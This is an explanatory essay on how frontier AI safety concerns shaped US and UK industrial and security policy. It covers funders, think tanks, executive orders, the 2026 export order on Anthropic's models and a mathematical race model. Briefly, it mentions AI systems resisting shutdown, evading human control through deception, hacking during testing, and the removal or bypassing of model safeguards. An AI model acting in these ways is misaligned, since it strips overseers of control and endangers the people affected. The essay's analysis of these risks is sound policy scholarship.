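# How frontier AI safety concerns became part of industrial strategy and national security policy

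## What the subject is and where it began

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or loss of human control. In 2014 it was a small area of research. *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced many readers to the subject and dealt with machines that nobody yet knew how to build. By 2026 AI safety had become a concern for the US Commerce Department and stock market investors. On 12 June of that year the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In October it filed a prospectus to sell shares, in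 which it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The 2014 book uses similar words to the 2026 order and prospectus, but that doesn't prove that the early worries produced the later policies. Governments controlled exports and backed chipmakers long before anyone lobbied them about superintelligence.

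### The original claims and the basic terms

The early safety case consisted of three claims, about users, machines and developers. The first is that a capable enough system lowers the skill a person needs to do great damage, for instance with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The second is that people could lose control of a system that pursues a badly specified goal. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Much of the dispute since has been about whether real AI systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly.

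The claim about developers is that a race leads them to cut testing. If two laboratories each want to finish first and testing takes months, the one that tests longer falls behind, so both test less, even if both would have preferred to go slowly. This reasoning applies to states as well as companies, and it holds even if the machine has no goals of its own. A careful developer has to choose between testing thoroughly and keeping up, and some concluded that careful developers should try to stay ahead of careless ones.

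Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power used to train and run these models. Industrial policy is government action to build up or protect chosen industries through money, permits, purchases or trade rules.

### Timeline

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
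- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, and Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.
- 2021: Former OpenAI researchers concerned about safety found Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
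- July 2023: The paper "Frontier AI Regulation" appears, and four companies form the Frontier Model Forum.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- June 2025: The US government renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- March 2026: The Pentagon deems Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.
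- June 2026: The Commerce Department imposes its licence rule on Anthropic's models on the 12th and has lifted it by the 30th, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading after the biggest public offering on record, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

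### How "frontier" became a policy word

Officials and journalists used the phrase "frontier AI" for years before it implied any danger. In *Frontier AI*, Nerlich (2023) searched news and journal databases and found the first clear uses around 2018. Quite a few came from Chinese sources, where the phrase meant little more than advanced research. In March 2018, for example, China's science minister promised to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues".

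The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 6 July 2023) made danger part of the definition. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so a program built only to find toxic molecules fell outside the definition, however dangerous it might be. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" mattered because many of the proposed practices would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous.

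"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed safety standards, a requirement for developers to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. It described self-regulation by the companies as unlikely to be enough. It also conceded that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify such models.

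Governments and companies took up the word "frontier" within four months. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. The British government had announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" in April. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Nerlich traced the wording of its explanation for the new name to a blog post by three of the white paper's authors. The Bletchley Park summit in November was organised around frontier AI.

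*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post for people in AI governance, recommends defining frontier AI by rank, as the best models of the moment. This definition leaves open whether those models are dangerous. The white paper's definition requires a model to be potentially dangerous, but the paper acknowledges that it was unclear where to draw the line. Legislators can avoid that problem by writing a numerical threshold into law, but such thresholds become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, notes that US export rules in the 1990s set a threshold for "high-performance computers" that officials had to update six times within a decade.

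Critics objected to the term almost at once. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the British summit, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined the term, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Nerlich's search doesn't support the claim that OpenAI coined it, since the term was in use by 2018. The white paper was also only partly the companies' work. Four of its 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft, while most of the rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. But OpenAI also published the paper on its own site, and people at the companies helped write the definition that governments then adopted.

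By September 2026 the Los Angeles Times was describing incidents in which AI models had hacked companies and broken into government websites during testing, so the charge that the risks were imaginary now looks wrong about hacking. These incidents fall short of a threat to humanity's survival. Another objection applies whether or not the forecasts come true, because attention is limited. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that looking for risks which might never exist draws attention away from faulty and prejudiced AI already used in policing and job interviews.

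Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, attacked the metaphor. They argued that the frontier had served in American history as a licence for land grabs and rule-breaking, and that AI companies were taking copyrighted data much as gold miners had taken water. They also feared that talk of a national struggle with China would excuse American use of tools that Americans call dangerous in a rival's hands. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term outright. The historical analogy is suggestive, but it is hard to show that a word caused a policy, and in the case of China the policy came first, since Washington had restricted chip sales nine months before the white paper appeared.

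### Securitization, and how to recognise it

In political science, securitization is the process by which an issue leaves ordinary politics. It is unrelated to the financial practice of the same name. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures follow that normal rules would have blocked or slowed, such as secrecy, emergency powers or orders without a hearing. If the audience does not accept it, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The theory takes no position on whether the threat is real, so it applies to both accurate warnings and false alarms.

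Evidence for the speaker's part consists of dated statements in which the speaker names a threat, says what it endangers and demands urgent action. A share prospectus is poor evidence, even if it mentions existential risk, because it is written for investors, the law requires companies to disclose risks in it, and it contains no request for emergency powers. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

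Acceptance is harder to identify, partly because the audience might be ministers, legislators, judges or voters. The best evidence is people with power repeating the claim in their own documents and then committing money or votes to it. Britain's renamed taskforce is an example, although governments routinely set up publicly funded teams. Opinion polls are weaker evidence. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, cites polling in which a plurality of voters rated AI an "extremely important" issue, but that measures attention more than consent.

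There is a fairly good case for calling the June 2026 order exceptional. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg obtained and Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reproduced in part, also covered any "deemed export", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. But the letter cited existing export laws, so only the use of the power was new.

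The rest of the sequence is harder to find in this case. The letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic believed the cause was a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction when the government raised its concerns. Nobody made a public case to an audience beforehand. Perhaps nobody needed to, because researchers and the companies themselves had been issuing warnings for years, and Anthropic had held back an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for fear of misuse. The order may instead have been plain executive discretion, in which case "securitization" overstates what happened.

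The influence of AI safety concerns also has to be separated from that of an older habit in American government, which is to treat economic and national security as one. Glickman argues in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* that "tech" as a category has depended on this habit since the mid-1980s. Military involvement goes back further. A Pentagon research office opened in 1962 turned AI from a handful of small projects into a large field, and in the 1970s defence planners hoped that better electronics would make up for the Soviet advantage in soldiers. Under Reagan, trade policy and defence spending helped American chipmakers against Japanese competition. In Glickman's account, the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, continues this tradition. If she is right, chip subsidies can be explained without any fear of runaway AI. Showing that safety concerns shaped a policy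 therefore requires identifying a feature that the older habit would not have produced, such as a test for whether a model deceives its overseers.

### Safety, security and national advantage

The subject is difficult partly because people use similar language for different worries. A safety concern is about harm to anyone from an AI system or its use, wherever the system comes from. A security concern involves an adversary who means to injure a state or its people. A wish for national advantage doesn't depend on a threat, since a country can want to be richer or stronger than its neighbours even in a peaceful world. An official may hold all three at once, and a document can move between them within a paragraph.

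Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model, given enough hardware, without the developer's filters or monitoring. For safety, the loss of those protections matters more than the thief's nationality. The Manhattan Institute playbook mentions researchers who removed the safeguards from Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download, for less than $200. A thief could try the same with a stolen model.

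A security official looks first at who might steal from an AI company. In its prospectus, as CBS News summarised it, Anthropic warned of intrusion by states, groups they sponsor and insiders, including people who might take a job at the company under a false identity. Someone whose aim is national advantage sees such theft as a loss of the country's lead. The Manhattan Institute puts defending American laboratories against hacking and espionage first among its ways to keep the country's "strategic lead in AI development", but does not include it in its separate list of protections against AI-powered threats.

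Safety researchers, security officials and people seeking national advantage all want model weights protected, so a rule that protects them is little evidence of why it was written. Other cases separate the motives better. If an American agency stole the weights of a Chinese model, people seeking national advantage and most security officials would count that as a gain, while a safety researcher would see one more copy outside its developer's controls. If an American company published its weights for anyone to download, the safeguards would be as easy to remove as after a theft, yet an official who wanted the world to build on American technology might welcome the release.

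The June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. That makes some sense as a precaution against espionage, but it is much harder to defend as a safety measure, because it would shut out any foreign staff who test the models for dangerous behaviour and would do nothing about an American insider with a copy of the file.

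## How safety funders and advisers entered government

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided much of the money used to bring AI safety concerns to Washington. They are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has long had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some of them concluded that this meant reducing the risk of human extinction, and they ranked AI among the main dangers.

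Foundations can influence regulation indirectly by paying for research centres. Officials may then hire the centres' experts, who help to draft rules once they are in office. The career of Jason Matheny, an economist and former intelligence official, includes all of these steps.

### A think tank about security

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as its director. In its public account of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation said that governments would face growing demands to act on AI, and that good advice could matter a great deal when they did. It also criticised national security officials as "overly focused on technological superiority", arguing that being ahead doesn't prevent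 accidents and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make an arms race worse.

Matheny appealed to the foundation because he worried about new technologies and because defence and intelligence officials trusted him. He had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Most of the people he recruited also came from government or security studies, so the result was a fairly conventional security think tank, though its funder was unusual. William Hannas had been a China science and technology analyst at the CIA, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's appeals court. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy and had studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

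Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that it led to premature regulation, and said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, but the foundation still recommended another $38.9 million that August. Together with $8 million from January, this brought its total support to about $102 million in less than three years.

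### From CSET to the White House and RAND

Matheny held several senior posts in the Biden White House until June 2022. Government records reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that his recruits included Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets a federal agency borrow a specialist from a university or think tank while the home institution keeps paying the salary. Georgetown paid Buchanan and the government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so taxpayers bore the cost of his government work, although Open Philanthropy had paid for nearly all of CSET.

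Buchanan helped design the restrictions on chip sales to China. The Washington Examiner pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time the two men joined the administration, and Anthropic later lobbied to keep chip controls. But in early 2021 Anthropic was a new company with no product, and it sent its letter about the controls after Trump returned to office in 2025, more than two years after the first controls. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

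In July 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy began supporting his work there in April 2023, and in October it gave a further $10.5 million for him to spend at his discretion. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record kept by the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, shows that he put money into a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for the study of China and a research fund meant to inform policymakers. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million for him to spend at his discretion, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cites his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as part of the reason.

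### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies report on how they trained, protected and tested their most powerful models. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

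Days before the signing, Matheny acknowledged that RAND was helping with the order. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Senator Ted Cruz set out these accounts in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The overlap is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when the drafting was probably well advanced. He may have been recommending in public what he knew the White House already intended.

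The letter is partisan and treats the order as a plan for censorship. It also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Cruz's concern about people with more than one role was better supported. In September 2023 Matheny was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors. Tasha McCauley, who had a part-time post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November. The reporting rule would apply to both companies. These roles don't show what either person told the White House, but an official reading RAND's advice would have had good reason to ask.

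### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Fellowships put many more people into government than moves at Matheny's level do, though in junior posts. The best-known AI fellowship is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy supports and on whose board Matheny has sat. Horizon selects people who know about technology, helps them find a host office and pays them while they work there. Congressional offices have small staffs and few engineers, so they welcome a specialist they don't have to pay. Fellows gain experience and contacts that help them get permanent jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors.

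Politico made these arrangements widely known in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's report that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators whom Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on to help him lead on AI legislation each had a fellow. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

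Politico documented who paid the fellows and where they worked. It inferred that the network was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, which critics feared would distract Congress from rules on present harms. Lazzaro went further and called the influence covert, but her account doesn't identify a bill or clause that a fellow changed. The arrangement is still a reasonable concern, because junior staff often decide which experts and proposals a senator sees, and those decisions leave little trace.

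Buchanan has defended the use of the 1970 law by noting that Congress passed it to bring technical academics into government and that Trump has used it too. That is a good defense in his own case, but a less complete one for fellows whose salaries come from a donor with views on the policy in question.

AI safety donors adopted an existing practice. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a large investor in AI, had indirectly paid staff at the White House science office. The sums are small compared with ordinary lobbying. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $246,564 in December 2021 for a policy fellowship on AI and cybersecurity, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022.

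By 2026 far more people wanted this kind of work. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, received over 3,700 applications for the fellowship programme from which it chose that year's AI safety fellows. Its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a sample of the fellows' work, a long memo on Executive Order 14409. The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) help set secret tests for AI models and alone decide which models meet the threshold. The memo proposes that research centres under government contract do the testing instead, and estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year. Officials seldom have time to work out such details, so an outsider with a finished proposal has a decent chance of being heard. The number of applicants shows interest in the job but is little guide to what the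 fellows will achieve.

### The British route

The British government hired people directly from the field. Many of them had spent time at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford in 2018 and later became an independent non-profit. Markus Anderljung, who was lead author on the "Frontier AI Regulation" white paper, worked there, and Toner was an affiliate before she joined CSET.

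In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair its new AI taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, had published an essay in the Financial Times two months earlier calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had become alarmed about it, and Paul Christiano, who ran a small research group on keeping AI under human control. The board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, one of GovAI's founders, joined the taskforce from OpenAI that autumn.

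AI safety researchers in Britain therefore had government posts and a share in a £100 million budget within months, while most of their American counterparts were still advising from outside government. British ministers had chosen them openly, which left less for investigative reporters to uncover, but the same questions arose about investments and former employers.

### How the field reaches agreement

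A senator in 2023 could have asked a fellow, a RAND researcher and an employee of an AI company about the risks of AI and heard much the same from each. The value of that agreement depends on how they reached it, a question examined in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024). The paper treats the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and studies four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

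The study's main finding is that recruitment and research reinforce each other. It illustrates this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, follows debates on the forums, and takes a job at an AI company because of them. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers posted on those forums. Each stage is voluntary and sensible, yet someone who goes through all of them may seldom meet an informed person who rejects the starting assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes stricter standards for the field, highlights the heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the risk of "monoculture" that the study describes. Relying on reputation saves time, because nobody can check every argument, but it also helps a respected person's mistakes spread.

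The study has limits as evidence about government. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to look closely at neighbouring groups, such as researchers who work on bias and other present harms of AI, so they can't show that safety researchers rely on trust more than anyone else does. Their description also fits CSET's founders poorly. Hannas had formed his views at the CIA and Baker as a judge, so if they agreed with safety researchers about something, it was probably not because they had read the same work.

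### What officials already wanted

Rivalry with China is enough to explain why Washington restricted chip sales. Congress had set up its commission on AI and national security before CSET existed, and the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much American technology. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked throughout his career to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI and that the technology is safe. CSET's experts could tell officials which restrictions would have the most effect, and that may well have influenced how the restrictions were designed. But officials already wanted to hold China back, and Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 against putting technological superiority first.

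The 2023 reporting rule is much harder to explain by rivalry with China, because it applied to American companies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied the rule to models that could pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of dangerous capabilities, including evading human control through deception, were the same as those in the white paper on frontier AI published less than four months earlier. An official concerned only with China would have had little reason to include the deception example.

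This is good evidence that ideas from AI safety reached the order, but it doesn't show who brought them. RAND may have, but so may the AI companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write the white paper, and in July the leading companies had promised the White House that they would test models before release. The order also had sections on privacy, civil rights and workers, so ideas from AI safety did not crowd out everything else in the way Politico's critics had feared.

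Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his advisers dismissed Biden's safety policies as burdensome. By May 2026, however, they were close to adopting similar measures, according to Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026). Open Philanthropy's network is unlikely to have persuaded them. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and this probably influenced them more than any adviser did. The tests in Trump's Executive Order 14409 cover cyber capabilities, which the NSA would want to know about in any case, whereas Biden's order had also covered deception.

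## The argument that safety requires staying ahead

Not everyone who feared AI accidents shared Open Philanthropy's distrust of technological superiority. Some had come to believe that, for safety's sake, a careful company or country should stay ahead of its rivals. Their case is the lead argument. It explains how someone can think AI might end in catastrophe and still work to build it quickly, and it gives a safety reason to officials who wanted to beat China anyway. The argument has four premises:

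- Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any single developer decides.
- Some developers would take more care over it than others.
- The developer in front has the most influence on the rules and habits that others adopt.
- That developer can also spend part of its lead on caution, for example by testing a model for three more months while its rivals catch up.

If all these premises are true, careful developers should race. The argument is weaker if any of them is false. If nobody else were going to build the technology, a worried developer could stop, and if all developers were equally careless, it would hardly matter who won.

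### The company version

In May 2015, a few months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, said that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affected society. It also promised that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The promise responds to the danger of a race, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which projects count as careful.

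Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a narrower claim, that safety researchers need access to frontier models. It argues that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them could prove it. Anthropic concedes a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

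These are reasons to be near the front, and a company a few months behind the leader could do most of the same research. The pressure to be first comes mainly from the cost of frontier models, since customers and investors pay for the best one. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that the essay hardly mentions incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster. He also asked why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety research. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier. The company later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as pushing it. It is hard to prove what impression the leaders gave, but the company's drift from near the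 front to the front is what we would expect from the incentives Matuschak described.

### The national version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff who later started an investment fund, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of these automated researchers, which might make a decade of progress in a year or less. During that period, a country with a short lead would become vastly more powerful than its rivals.

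Aschenbrenner also argued, more explicitly than most, that a lead would make AI development safer. He expected the most dangerous stage to come when automated researchers were improving AI faster than humans could check the results. He thought a country with a two-year lead could pause for some months at that stage to work on controlling its systems, but that two months would be too short a lead to allow this. He therefore wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from China at once, and he expected the US government to take over their work before the end of the decade.

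Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI by building quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use this advantage to become militarily superior, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it.

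In the national version of the argument, "careful" refers to how a country would use the power that AI gives it. Amodei prefers democracies for this reason, which is a reasonable political judgement but doesn't make their engineers any better at controlling a machine. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, agrees that the United States should stop autocracies from dominating the world through AI, but points out that an uncontrolled system would be extremely dangerous wherever it was built. The national version therefore also has to assume that the leading democracy would slow down when it had the chance.

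### A model of the race

Eleven years before Aschenbrenner's essays, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model of how much caution a lead allows. Each team in the model has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety.

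Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5. The rival takes no precautions, so it scores 0.5. To beat it, the leader must keep its own safety below 0.3, the size of its lead, which makes the chance of disaster at least 70%. If the leader's capability were only 0.55, its lead would be 0.05 and the chance of disaster would be at least 95%.

Most rivals would also prefer to avoid a disaster, and in the model, how far they will go to win depends on their enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, while at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

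| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the rival would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake a leader whose safety is 0.6. Winning would then give the rival a 30% chance of a success worth 1 to it, while losing would give it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the rival gains nothing by lowering its safety. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, though, the rival could win with a safety of 0.4, for an expected value of 0.4 compared with 0.35 from losing.

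In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between competing teams does as much for safety as doubling the lead. They recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, whereas people who argue that safety requires staying ahead recommend extending the lead.

The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is one half with two teams, two thirds with three and four fifths with five. This is a problem for the company version of the argument, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about safety, and each company added a team. More teams can reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

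The modellers were surprised to find that more knowledge also made the race more dangerous. If two teams in the same example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Public rankings of AI models may have a similar effect, though they also help outsiders see which models need testing.

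### What the model leaves out

The percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that real teams would have only vague information, dislike some rivals more than others, and react to one another over time.

The model also has no inherently careful teams, which is a bigger omission for the argument for staying ahead. All teams have the same preferences and differ only in capability, so only a large lead or mild rivals can make a team safe. The model can therefore show that good intentions may not help much in a close race, but not that the right team should win.

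The model also treats each team's capability as fixed, whereas racing in practice means spending money to raise it. If two rivals both double their spending, the gap between them may stay the same while powerful AI arrives sooner, with less safety research done. Teams in the model can't steal a rival's work or copy its published methods, but both happen in reality and would make a lead smaller than it looks.

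Other omissions make the paper's model too pessimistic. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator, and another argued that a system has to be safe in some respects to work at all. Some precautions bring in money, since a bank won't buy an AI system that leaks its customers' details. But the bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether the system could help someone make a pathogen, and the paper's model best describes precautions of this kind.

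### Objections to the premises

The argument that somebody else will build powerful AI anyway is more convincing for a company than for the United States. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. But if Washington stopped all its companies, the rest of the world would probably take longer to reach the same point, because several of the strongest developers would be gone. China might still get there, though The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes its AI industry as directed mainly at economic growth, and finds no evidence that its laboratories are deeply involved with the military. Americans who assume that China is racing towards superintelligence may help to start the race they fear. The counterargument is that intentions can change quickly once a technology works, and a government can't plan on the assumption that they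 won't.

The strongest evidence that the leader influences norms is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea. Anthropic had to be a serious competitor for others to copy it, but it didn't have to be in the lead, since OpenAI had the strongest public model at the time.

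*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the belief that a lead will last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for an advantage that vanishes so quickly. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner has two answers. The first is that a few points on a test are a poor measure of how many months apart two countries are, and a lead of months could be decisive if AI begins to do AI research. The second is that the size of the gap depends partly on policy, which is why supporters of the lead argument want tighter security and controls on chips. The first answer raises a problem, because a leader will be least willing to give up any months of its lead when months are decisive.

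Abiri mainly criticizes a cruder idea, that a country must drop safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". His examples include Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and OpenAI, which told the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted a lead partly to allow time for caution. In much of the American policy that Abiri describes, officials adopted the part about winning and left out the part about slowing down. That doesn't refute the original argument, but anyone who makes it to a government should expect to lose control over which part officials adopt.

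Abiri also denies that safety rules slow developers much. If he is right, a careful developer hardly needs a lead. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which overstates the standards' role. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. It isn't obvious that the same holds for a rule that could delay a frontier model for months while a rival releases its own.

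The Cairo Review objects that racing makes rivals more hostile. It accepts that frontier AI could cause catastrophes and that governments should secure it, but calls Anthropic's combination of safety with a decisive lead over China "analytically unstable". The more convincingly an American company argues that AI could cause military or biological disasters, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more reason Beijing has to see American laboratories as part of a military programme. Beijing may then treat any proposed safety standard as a way to hold China back. In the 2013 model, a country gains nothing by doubling its lead if doing so also doubles its rival's enmity.

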